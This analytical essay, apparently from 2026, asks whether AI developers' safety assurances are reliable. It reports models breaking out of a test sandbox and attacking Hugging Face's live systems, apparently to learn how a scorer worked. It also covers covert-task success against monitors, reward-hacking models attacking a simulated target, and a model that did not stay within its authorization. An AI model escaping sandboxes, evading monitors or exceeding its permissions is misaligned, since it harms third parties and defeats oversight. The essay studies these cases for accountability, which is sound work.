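Anthropic raised its rating in its August Risk Report, a change that Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported on August 14. On September 1, Anthropic repeated in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the new rating reflected "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures", even though it believed its arguments probably still supported the lower rating.

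The Next Web draws too sharp a contrast when it describes this as a response to uncertainty rather than to new evidence, because an incident that makes a company less sure of its own judgement is evidence about that judgement. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the company's assessments are unreliable, and that the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1% if they are and 0.1% if they aren't, which makes the overall risk 0.28%. If incidents like these are three times as likely when assessments are unreliable, they raise the 20% to about 43% and the overall risk to about 0.49%. The risk has nearly doubled, even though nothing catastrophic has happened and every argument about the models themselves may still be sound.

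So the change was in the right direction, and it came before the investigation that found fault with the models. It is less clear what would change the rating again. According to the September card, Mythos 5.1 is the first model to beat Mythos Preview on tests of covert ability. In one test, it completed a hidden task undetected in 22% of attempts with reasoning off and 13.9% with reasoning on. Mythos Preview had scored 15%, against the weaker monitor used then. Anthropic decided that this didn't significantly weaken its case and left the rating at "low". That may well be correct, but Anthropic named no result in the card that would have raised the rating.

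Outsiders can also judge, without waiting for an incident, whether a developer had good support for an assurance at the time. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* did this for a different danger, AI automating research. Anthropic had called the catastrophic risk very low, and METR, an independent evaluator, thought the report didn't adequately support this.

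### OpenAI's attack and its shelved model

OpenAI's incident was a different kind of failure because its models broke out of a test environment that was isolated, though imperfectly. They exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get out, then entered Hugging Face's live systems. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. Anthropic's four incidents each involved a single model working alone.

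Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack, with easy exploits, to measure models' willingness rather than their skill. None of its production models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to hack rewards attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs. This suggests that reward hacking in training makes such an attack more likely and may have contributed to the real one, although the evidence is about Anthropic's models, not OpenAI's.

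The attack is a weaker test of calibration than Anthropic's incidents. It neither confirms nor refutes OpenAI's 2025 finding that training had reduced o3's covert actions, because that finding concerned an older model and a different behaviour. But the attack does show that good results for a single model may not carry over to hundreds of agents that can communicate.

In September, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorized to do, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. This is good evidence that an alignment test can stop a commercial release. It is much weaker evidence about how many flaws such tests catch, because the flaws they miss are in the models that companies release. People outside OpenAI also can't check whether it was right to hold the model back, since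 the model won't get the public use that might have shown it to be safe.

| Assurance or decision | Date | What came later | What this shows | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview: "Very low, but higher than for previous models" | April | Anthropic found that Opus 4.7, a less capable model, had attacked a company it recognized as real | Models below the rated one could already do real harm | That catastrophic risk was higher than "very low" |
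| Mythos 5: "very low"; behaviour roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 | June 9 | Malicious package on 15 systems; much worse results than Opus 4.8 in two later tests | Audits missed how severe the misalignment was | That the model had goals of its own |
| Opus 5: "very low"; no new concerning properties | July 24 | Safer than Mythos 5 in most later tests | The comparison with the earlier model mostly held | That the earlier model was a good yardstick |
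| Break-ins "closer to a harness and operational failure" | July 30 | September finding of biased reasoning and recklessness | A model's own account of its beliefs is weak evidence | That the misconfiguration didn't matter |
| Rating raised to "low" | August | September investigation found worse behaviour than Anthropic had reported before | The change was in the right direction | That "low" is the right level |
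| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | September | No public release to learn from | A test can stop a product | That tests catch everything |

### A record that could earn trust

One year and a handful of cases can't show whether developers' assurances are reliable, but a record over several years could if the assurances were easier to score. In each assurance, the developer would have to give the probability of a specific event that sometimes happens, such as a model entering a third party's system without permission within a year of release. Developers would also have to say in advance which findings would raise a rating.

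Someone then has to keep looking for the events. The January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months, so a developer that had scored its record in June would have counted a failure as a success. Anthropic's wider search shows that a company can check hundreds of millions of transcripts once it has a reason to. For a record to be trustworthy, the developer would have to report a search of that size every year, whether or not a competitor had just had an accident, and outsiders would have to decide what counted as an event. The developer would also have to list errors about the model separately from errors about its surroundings, because a company could get much better at sealing its test environments without learning anything about its models.

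For example, suppose a developer makes 40 predictions over several years and gives each event a 10% chance. About four should happen. If ten or more did, the developer would almost certainly have been overconfident, since a well-calibrated one would see that many only about 0.5% of the time. If about four happened, and the models it rated riskier later caused more trouble, its ratings would deserve some trust for similar models. A developer that made one prediction for each of eight models a year would need five years to collect 40, and by then nobody would be using the first models. It could collect them faster by making several predictions for each model, but predictions about the same model would tend to be wrong together.

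## Does competition reward true safety claims?

A developer is more likely to keep an honest record of its predictions if customers reward honesty. Customers might do so, since few people want to buy a dangerous product. But honesty can also put a developer at a disadvantage if careless competitors can make the same claims at lower cost.

### A market for lemons

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how bad products can drive out good ones when only sellers can tell them apart. His main example was used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad one). Owners know how well their cars run, but buyers don't, so good cars and lemons sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they keep them, and most of the cars for sale are lemons.

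The same could happen with AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that buyers value a safe system at 100 and an unsafe one at 40. A safe system costs 80 to make and an unsafe one costs 30, and half of the systems for sale are safe. Buyers who can't tell which is which will pay the average value:

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70.

Careful developers would lose 10 on every sale, so they leave the market. Buyers realize that only unsafe systems remain, and the price falls to 40. Nobody makes a safe system, even though it would have been worth 20 more to its buyer than it cost to make.

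Careful developers can stay in the market if at least two-thirds of the systems are safe, since the average value is then at least 80. But a careless developer still makes 50 more on each sale. If one of 100 equal-sized developers switches from careless to careful, it pays 50 more per system and raises the average value by only 0.6. As Akerlof observes, most of the reward for good quality goes to sellers as a group.

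With many grades of quality, trade can stop altogether. In Akerlof's example, the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and each car is worth 1.5 times as much to a buyer. At any price p in that range, only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell. Those cars are worth an average of p/2 to their owners and 0.75p to buyers, so buyers refuse to pay p. Nobody trades, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

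### What a certificate has to cost

Careful developers could return if they could show convincingly that their systems were safe. Suppose buyers will pay 100 for a system with a safety certificate and 40 for one without. A careful developer makes 20 on a certified sale before paying for the certificate, so it can afford to spend at most 20 on it. A careless developer makes 10 without a certificate and 70 with one, so it will imitate the careful developer unless a certificate would cost it more than 60.

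Economists call this signalling. Michael Spence studied how workers use education to show employers that they are productive. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), signalling works only if its cost differs enough between senders. If a certificate costs both kinds of developer 15, both buy it, so buyers can't use it to tell the developers apart and again pay 70.

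Real tests are imperfect, and small changes in how developers use them can determine whether the market survives. Suppose a free test passes every safe system and 40% of unsafe ones. Systems that pass are worth about 83 on average, just enough to keep careful developers in business. If careless developers can take the test up to five times, as in the earlier example of retrained models, about 92% of unsafe systems eventually pass. The average value of passing systems then falls to about 71, and careful developers leave. This also assumes that the tester has no reason to favour careless developers.

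### Disclosure, liability and reputation

Voluntary disclosure can work without a certificate if developers can prove how good their systems are. Suppose equal numbers of systems are worth 100, 70 and 40, and proof costs nothing. Buyers would pay 70 for a system of unknown quality, so developers with systems worth 100 prove it. The remaining systems are worth 55 on average, so developers with systems worth 70 prove it too. Buyers can then assume that any developer offering no proof has a system worth 40.

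In practice, this process often stops early. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau et al., 2026) notes that sellers pick favourable results, delay or bury bad ones, and make their reports hard to follow. Food companies tend to volunteer nutrition facts when the facts are good, which is why mandatory labels have changed what people buy.

Disclosure is even weaker when failures are rare. If an unsafe system usually takes ten years to fail, a careful developer and a careless one can both truthfully publish a year of clean results. Imitating the careful developer then costs the careless one nothing, but it would have to cost more than 60 for disclosure to tell them apart. If the first failure is a catastrophe, the evidence that distinguishes the two developers comes too late to prevent it.

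Liability makes unsafe systems expensive to sell. Suppose an unsafe system has a 20% chance of causing an accident, a safe one has a 1% chance, and a developer guarantees to pay the victims 400 if an accident happens. On average, the guarantee costs a careless developer with an unsafe system 80 and a careful developer with a safe one 4, which meets both conditions for a useful signal. But if the chances are 0.1% for the unsafe system and 0.005% for the safe one, the guaranteed payment has to exceed 60,000 to deter a careless developer. A careless developer with only 10,000 to lose on each system would expect to pay at most 10, so it could offer the guarantee anyway.

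Delay has a similar effect. If the developer discounts future costs by 10% a year, an expected payment of 60 in ten years counts as only about 23 today, and the company might no longer exist when the payment is due. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) reports that some AI providers have offered unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales. But a provider can't pay more than it owns, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be nobody left to pay or collect.

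Insurers could cover larger losses, and Tomei and colleagues hope that careful pricing would discourage exaggerated safety claims. When insurance for commercial property became more expensive in the United States, some owners replaced their roofs to get better rates. An insurer can inspect a roof, but if it can't tell careful AI developers from careless ones, it has to charge each of them 42 to cover the 400 guarantee, the average of 4 and 80. Careful developers can afford only 20, so they don't buy insurance, and the insurer has its own lemons problem. Akerlof used the same reasoning to explain why older people had trouble getting medical insurance. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems are hard to assess because they are opaque, and that many industries could suffer losses at once if they rely on the same underlying model.

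A developer with a good reputation can lose future sales if it is caught selling an unsafe system. Suppose that a trusted developer sells one system a year at 100 and could secretly save 50 by making this year's system unsafe. If buyers find out, they will pay only 40 from the next year on, and its yearly profit will fall from 20 to 10. If next year's money is worth 90% of this year's, losing 10 every year from then on is equivalent to losing 90 today. Cheating is therefore profitable unless the chance of exposure within the year is above 50/90, or about 56%. Reputation can deter cheating when an unsafe product would fail every week, but it is a much weaker deterrent when the failure is rare or years away, or so catastrophic that there would be no future sales to lose.

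### Where AI differs from used cars

Akerlof's sellers know the quality of what they sell, but AI developers may not. Anthropic seems to have sincerely misjudged Mythos 5. Akerlof notes that trade continues when buyers and sellers share the same estimates of quality. Suppose that every developer uses a method that costs 55 and produces a safe system half the time, and that nobody can tell which systems are safe. Buyers pay 70, so developers make 15 on each sale. Nobody lies, but half of the systems are unsafe. This danger of false acceptance doesn't depend on honest developers leaving the market. Competition may make it worse, because developers who overestimate their own systems will make the most attractive claims.

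People who never bought the system may also suffer the harm. If an unsafe system costs its seller 30 and is worth 40 to its buyer, selling it is profitable even if it does 200 of damage to others on average. Perfect information would solve the problem in Akerlof's model, but here a buyer who knew exactly how dangerous the system was would still buy it, unless they cared about the people harmed or had to pay for the damage.

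Buyers may not pay for alignment at all. Customers care whether a coding agent deletes their files, so developers have a commercial reason to prevent that. Customers have less reason to pay for the absence of a hidden objective that won't affect the agent's work while they use it. If they value an aligned system at 100 and a misaligned one at 95, the difference of 5 doesn't cover an extra 50 in development costs. Careful developers would then be at a competitive disadvantage even if buyers could easily check a model's objectives.

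### An experiment with hidden AI quality

Erlei and colleagues tested how people choose among AI systems when they can't see which ones are good. They recruited 330 people online, who each made ten decisions about whether pictures of skin showed cancer, ten about whether to approve loans, and ten about whether hotel reviews were genuine. For each decision, participants could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Participants found out immediately after each decision whether it was correct, and earned 30 coins if it was.

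Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score from earlier tests. A third of the lemons scored as well as the good systems. Another group, which faced nine lemons, also saw a measure of data quality that identified the one good system with certainty.

Seeing the accuracy score hardly changed how often people delegated, but it helped them choose better systems. It raised average earnings per task, out of a possible 300 coins, by about 36 coins when there were three lemons and 24 when there were six. With nine lemons, the gain was only 8 coins and could have been due to chance. The gains shrank roughly as one would expect from the share of high-scoring systems that were good, which was seven out of eight with three lemons, four out of six with six lemons, and one out of four with nine.

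Participants with full information earned about 91 coins more per task than those with none. But they delegated only 58% of their decisions, although they could always pick a system that was right 90% of the time. Participants without any scores learned surprisingly little over the 30 rounds. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many.

The experiment supports simple, honest labels in a market where good products are reasonably common. It provides little evidence about whether careful developers would survive, because Erlei and colleagues fixed the prices and the supply of systems, so no seller could leave. The lemons also failed most of the time, and their failures were easy to see, whereas a misaligned model might work well for years before it does anything wrong. Erlei and colleagues warn that if quality meant safety rather than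 accuracy, people might underestimate the risks even with full disclosure.

### Selling capability as safety

Safetywashing is the practice of presenting a product or research as safer, or more relevant to safety, than it is. Adam Scholl proposed the word in *Safetywashing*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, by analogy with "greenwashing". His example of greenwashing was a small butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron reportedly spent little to maintain and millions to advertise. His AI example was a new company that planned to train models to use every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". A reader replied that people in AI ethics were already using the term in 2018.

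Scholl accepted that greenwashing often does some good. *Beware safety-washing*, from January 2023, explains how the practice can still cause harm. A company that gains customers' approval from the label alone has less reason to do the work the label describes. In the earlier example, the certificate would no longer cost a careless developer more than 60, because anyone could print one.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues looked for safety benchmarks on which models improve simply by becoming more capable. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score, combining its results on 12 ordinary benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and medicine. They then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of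 the other. A higher safety score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −0.31 |
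| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so TruthfulQA ranked models much as another capability benchmark would.

The choice of formula can be enough to turn a safety measure into a capability measure. Researchers often measure how well calibrated a model is with the Brier score, the average squared difference between its stated confidence and the truth (1 if its answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). Lower is better. For a model that always states the same confidence, this equals

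(confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

A model that is right 60% of the time and always says 60% is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.24 (lower is better). A model that is right 95% of the time but always says 85% is less well calibrated, yet its score of about 0.06 looks much better. Ren and colleagues found that in chat models the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20.

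An improvement on a safety benchmark can be real even when scores correlate highly with capability. If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users benefit. But the improvement isn't evidence that the developer did anything for safety beyond building a more capable model, and that model may also know more about biological weapons. Ren and colleagues go too far when they conclude that alignment theory is counterproductive, because their alignment benchmarks measured which answers people liked, not whether a model had hidden objectives.

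"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" suggests that companies safetywash to look responsible, that researchers do it to win grants, and that people assume anything from a safety team is safety research. It proposes that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. Warnings from a benchmark's designers aren't enough. Google DeepMind, for instance, reported one part of a bias test as a safety result, though the designers meant that part only as a reading-comprehension check.

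Later studies of AI agents show that greater capability doesn't reliably raise every safety score. *LPS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long computer tasks and finds that more capable models are generally safer, though capability alone isn't enough. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared old and new models from nine product families. The newer model broke its constraints less often in five families and more often in four, including Grok, where the rate rose by about 23 percentage points. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that danger can grow even when safety scores improve, because a strong model can help with weapons that a weak one couldn't design.

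Developers can also choose which benchmark to advertise. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared 18 models from 2024 and 2025 on three agent-safety benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B was the best at not carrying out harmful tasks, but second worst at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it was given. On the third benchmark, where models judge records of agents' behaviour, it recognized only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. GPT-4.1-nano was the best at resisting hidden instructions, and o3-mini at recognizing harmless records. Meta, which makes Llama, and OpenAI, which makes the other two, could each have truthfully advertised a top safety score.

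One of these benchmarks even rewards a model that makes no judgement at all. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time. Its score is

2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) ≈ 0.69,

which beats five of the 21 real models that Wang and colleagues tested on it.

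Buyers can partly protect themselves by asking what a developer claims, what it tested, and whether the test supports the claim. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) recommends these questions to policymakers, mainly for claims about capability. They work just as well for a claim that a model is the "safest", but answering them takes time and expertise that many buyers don't have.

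### A withdrawn promise and some costly admissions

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

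This is fairly direct evidence of competitive pressure, because the exception depends on what competitors are doing. The old promise could have been a strong signal, since a careless developer would have had to pause much more often than a careful one to keep it. But a company gives up nothing by promising to pause until it actually has to, so the promise is a weak signal if the company can withdraw it before then. A developer that cares only about safety might also refuse to pause if pausing would simply put a less careful company in the lead, so the change doesn't show that Anthropic stopped caring about safety. Openly withdrawing a promise is also more honest than leaving it in place without intending to honour it.

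Developers have also published information that made them look bad. Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its own models, raised its risk rating, and withdrew some of its earlier claims about what the models had believed. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which presumably cost it sales. These actions don't fit a simple model in which companies make whatever safety claims sell best.

It isn't clear that honesty was rewarded, though. Anthropic began searching for break-ins only after OpenAI disclosed one, as the theory of voluntary disclosure would predict if silence had started to look suspicious. The victims of a break-in might also have discovered it themselves, and being caught hiding one could have hurt a developer more than admitting it. If a developer admitted that its model had a hidden objective no outsider could have found, that would be stronger evidence that developers are honest even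 when they could get away with silence.

### What sales records could show

Buyers' behaviour after such admissions would be more informative than the admissions themselves. Researchers could compare contract renewals, prices and insurance terms between developers that disclosed a problem and developers that had a similar problem exposed by someone else. They would have to account for new models released at about the same time, which can attract customers even as a company loses trust. Reliably detecting a fall in renewals from 90% to 85% would also require data on nearly 700 customers in each group, and developers rarely publish renewal figures.

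Researchers could get a clearer answer from an experiment with companies that are about to buy an AI system. They could offer systems with the same price and abilities, and randomly vary whether the safety claim was absent, unverified or verified by a competent outsider. If buyers were willing to pay as much for unverified claims as for verified ones, safetywashing would be profitable. If they were willing to pay enough extra for verified claims to more than cover the added cost of making the system safe, honest developers could compete. The experiment would need to test claims about hidden objectives as well as everyday reliability, because buyers may pay generously for reliability and nothing for assurance about hidden objectives.

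Researchers could then follow the claims for several years and check whether developers whose claims proved false lost more business than those whose claims held up. A premium for verified claims doesn't show that competition rewards true ones if buyers keep paying it to developers whose claims proved false.

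## Technologies certified safe that were not, and what audits can repair

Buyers who pay extra for a verified safety claim are trusting whoever verified it. Airlines, armed forces and mining companies have relied on certifiers for decades, and certifiers have sometimes approved machines and structures that soon killed many people. Investigators have worked out in detail how some of these mistakes happened.

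### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the first version of the Boeing 737 MAX on March 8, 2017, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). The MAX was the 12th model derived from the 737, so Boeing needed only an amendment to an existing certificate. In October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

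In both Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to such a fault within four seconds. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic, but Boeing didn't tell the FAA. Some Boeing staff had raised concerns about MCAS, but according to AirInsight (2020), the House committee concluded that the company dismissed them or did too little about them.

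The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, whose job was to represent the FAA while Boeing paid their salaries. Some of them knew about the simulator test and didn't report it either. The FAA had a clear reason to delegate, since Boeing's engineers understood the aircraft better than anyone at the agency, but doing so left it with no good way to find out what those engineers had left out. In its summary, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blames Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of transparency, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

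In December 2018, after the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the 737 MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the software wasn't fixed. The FAA still let the planes fly while Boeing worked on a fix. Boeing's concealment helps explain why the FAA originally approved the plane, but it doesn't fully explain the second crash.

### The RAF Nimrod

On September 2, 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. It was the largest loss of British service personnel in a single incident since the Falklands War. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the official 2009 review, says in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

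The Nimrod had a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in 2002. According to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer BAE Systems drew up the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence team the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as adviser, and the ministry paid for the work. Two of the design changes that the review examined, from about 1979 and 1989, were by British Aerospace, which later became BAE Systems, so BAE was partly looking for faults in its own earlier work.

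Everyone involved in the RAF Nimrod's safety case seems to have decided that the aircraft was safe before assessing it. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the review's finding of a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case became a box-ticking exercise. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

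Thirty years without a fire of this kind is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because at 95% confidence it only rules out a yearly chance above about 10% for the whole fleet. The aircraft also changed during that time, so the earlier years provide little evidence about the later design. The 12 years between the 1989 modification and the start of work on the safety case only rule out a yearly chance above about 22%.

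In November 2004, while work on the safety case was still under way, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. The review said this should have been a "wake up call". Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes how the ministry accepted BAE's work with little challenge, even though the work was incomplete and contained systematic errors. The review also called it regrettable that neither the ministry nor QinetiQ had asked "some intelligent questions".

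The ministry was paying and its own crews were flying, so it had good reason to want the truth, but it didn't expect to find any problems. The usual suspicion that certifiers please whoever pays them therefore doesn't explain this case very well. The Military Aviation Authority was created in 2010, and its *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014) reports that the British government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations. One of the four the government rejected was to rename safety cases "risk cases", a name that doesn't imply the system is safe.

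### The Brumadinho dam

On January 25, 2019, a dam holding waste from an iron mine collapsed near the Brazilian town of Brumadinho. Later that year, Mining Journal's *Vale planning measures increase safety factors* put the toll at about 250 dead and 21 missing. The mine's owner, Vale, had hired the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, to assess the dam. TÜV SÜD declared it stable in June 2018 and again in September.

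Those declarations depended on the dam's safety factor, which is its resistance divided by the forces that could make it fail. A dam with a calculated factor of 1.3 will hold unless engineers have overestimated its strength by more than 30%, while at 1.1 an overestimate of just over 10% would bring it down. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *O rompimento da barragem de Brumadinho foi causada por uma normalização* reports that in 2016 experts disagreed about which method to use, because one showed an imminent risk of failure and the other showed stability. It says TÜV SÜD then found a factor below the internationally recognized minimum, found the same problem again in 2018, and certified the dam anyway.

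The audit report did contain warnings. Engineering News' *Audit of burst Brazil dam found issues with drainage, monitoring* says that the report made 17 recommendations, noted cracks in the drainage channels and advised Vale to install equipment that could detect tiny movements in the soil. Vale said it had followed the recommendations. Its *Clarifications on the dam I of the Córrego do Feijão mine* also says that inspections on January 8 and January 22, three days before the collapse, found no change in the dam.

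Prosecutors alleged that Vale executives had pressed a TÜV SÜD engineer to sign the declaration or risk losing the contract, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil*. TÜV SÜD says that the declaration described the dam at the time, and that the accompanying report told Vale to avoid drilling, heavy machinery and detonations nearby. Even if that is right, the declaration gave the public a simple answer, while the conditions it depended on were in a technical report to Vale. An investigating committee found that Vale had put obtaining the declarations ahead of the dam's safety.

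More honest auditors might still have wrongly judged the dam safe. According to World Mine Tailings Failures' *Brumadinho Engineering History*, the analyses behind the dam's design followed almost universal practice but consistently overstated its stability. If so, a safety factor below the minimum should have worried people even more, and one slightly above it might have been falsely reassuring.

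The three certifiers failed at different points. The FAA never received an important piece of evidence, so better access would have helped. The ministry didn't properly examine the evidence it had, and a more sceptical reader would have helped there. TÜV SÜD calculated the unfavourable figure itself and signed anyway. It needed to be able to refuse without losing its client.

### What a list of failures leaves out

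Long inquiries usually follow failures, so the cases they examine are a selected sample. If clients paid for nine in ten certificates in some industry, they would also have paid for about nine in ten of the wrong ones, even if payment had no effect on anyone's judgement. Boeing employees had also represented the FAA on earlier aircraft with excellent safety records.

Commercial aviation as a whole is extremely safe. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated that about one in 13.7 million passenger boardings ended in death between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes, compared with about one in 350,000 between 1968 and 1977.

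Certification deserves some of the credit for making flying safer, along with better training, air traffic control and maintenance. Aviation also has advantages that alignment may lack. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, nobody can overlook a crash, and investigators usually find the cause in time to protect later passengers. Flying can therefore keep getting safer even when a certifier makes a terrible mistake.

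### An experiment on honest auditing

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested whether auditors' dependence on their clients matters. The researchers changed the audit arrangement for some plants and compared them with the rest. Since 1996, the state had required plants that might pollute heavily to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year and sent their measurements to the regulator.

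Under the rules, audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its licence. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than the measurements usually cost, so auditors were evidently skipping at least some of them.

Independent engineers measured the same pollutants at the same places soon afterwards. Auditors had reported that 7% of plants were over the limit for particulates, but the engineers found that 59% were. Auditors had put 73% of plants just under the limit, at 75–100% of it, while the engineers found only 19% there. The auditors seem to have invented passing figures that were ordinary enough not to attract attention.

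The experiment covered 473 plants and assigned about half of them at random to a new system. Each of these plants had to use a randomly chosen auditor, whom a central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineers made unannounced visits to check a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

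Checking even one reading in five is a strong deterrent. If the engineers choose readings independently, an auditor who falsifies ten has only about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that none of the ten is checked.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29% of readings to about 5%. This greatly increased what a clean reading was worth. In the old system, about 56% of readings really complied and auditors reported about 85% as complying, so at least

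28.8 / 84.5 ≈ 0.34,

or a third, of the clean readings were false. In the new system the same calculation gives about 8%. The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms working in both systems at the same time reported more truthfully in the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from selecting more honest auditors. This is much better evidence that incentives matter than inquiries into disasters provide.

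It is less clear which change mattered most, because the plants got all of them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If a plant can still choose its auditor, an auditor gains by being known as lenient, even if its work is occasionally checked. If a central fund pays auditors well but nobody checks their work, a plant can bribe them.

3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* says that the state's pollution board approved the reform and took part in the study from the start. The board could order a plant to accept its assigned auditor, and it could impose serious penalties. In the year before the experiment, about one in ten of the plants that later submitted audits had its water or electricity cut off at least once. An honest report about a dirty plant could therefore lead to penalties, which is presumably why plants cleaned up.

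### Who chooses and pays AI's auditors

On July 6, 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the first US law to require yearly independent audits of leading AI developers' safety practices. The audits begin in 2028 and apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, each developer must hire an auditor, publish a redacted report, and share the results with the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

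The developer therefore hires its own auditor, as Vale did and as plants did under Gujarat's old system. Starting in 2027, the law partly offsets this conflict of interest by prohibiting material misstatements about catastrophic risk, according to the National Law Review's *Client Alert- Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The attorney general can seek up to $3 million per violation. But even for the smallest company the law covers, that is at most 0.6% of annual revenue, and delaying a model could cost far more.

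As introduced in 2025, California bill AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency before they carry out audits that state law requires, and would give people a way to report misconduct. A public register would make it harder for a disgraced auditor to find new clients, but a developer could still choose the most lenient firm on it.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each promised to have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. An independent committee of each company's board will receive the findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, though the companies plan to meet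 regularly to set standards.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also doesn't specify who is qualified to do the assessments, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm to assess controls that the firm had helped design. Or it could agree on a scope too narrow to cover the main risks, then publish a favourable report that customers mistook for a general endorsement. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules, but she is right about what the accord omits.

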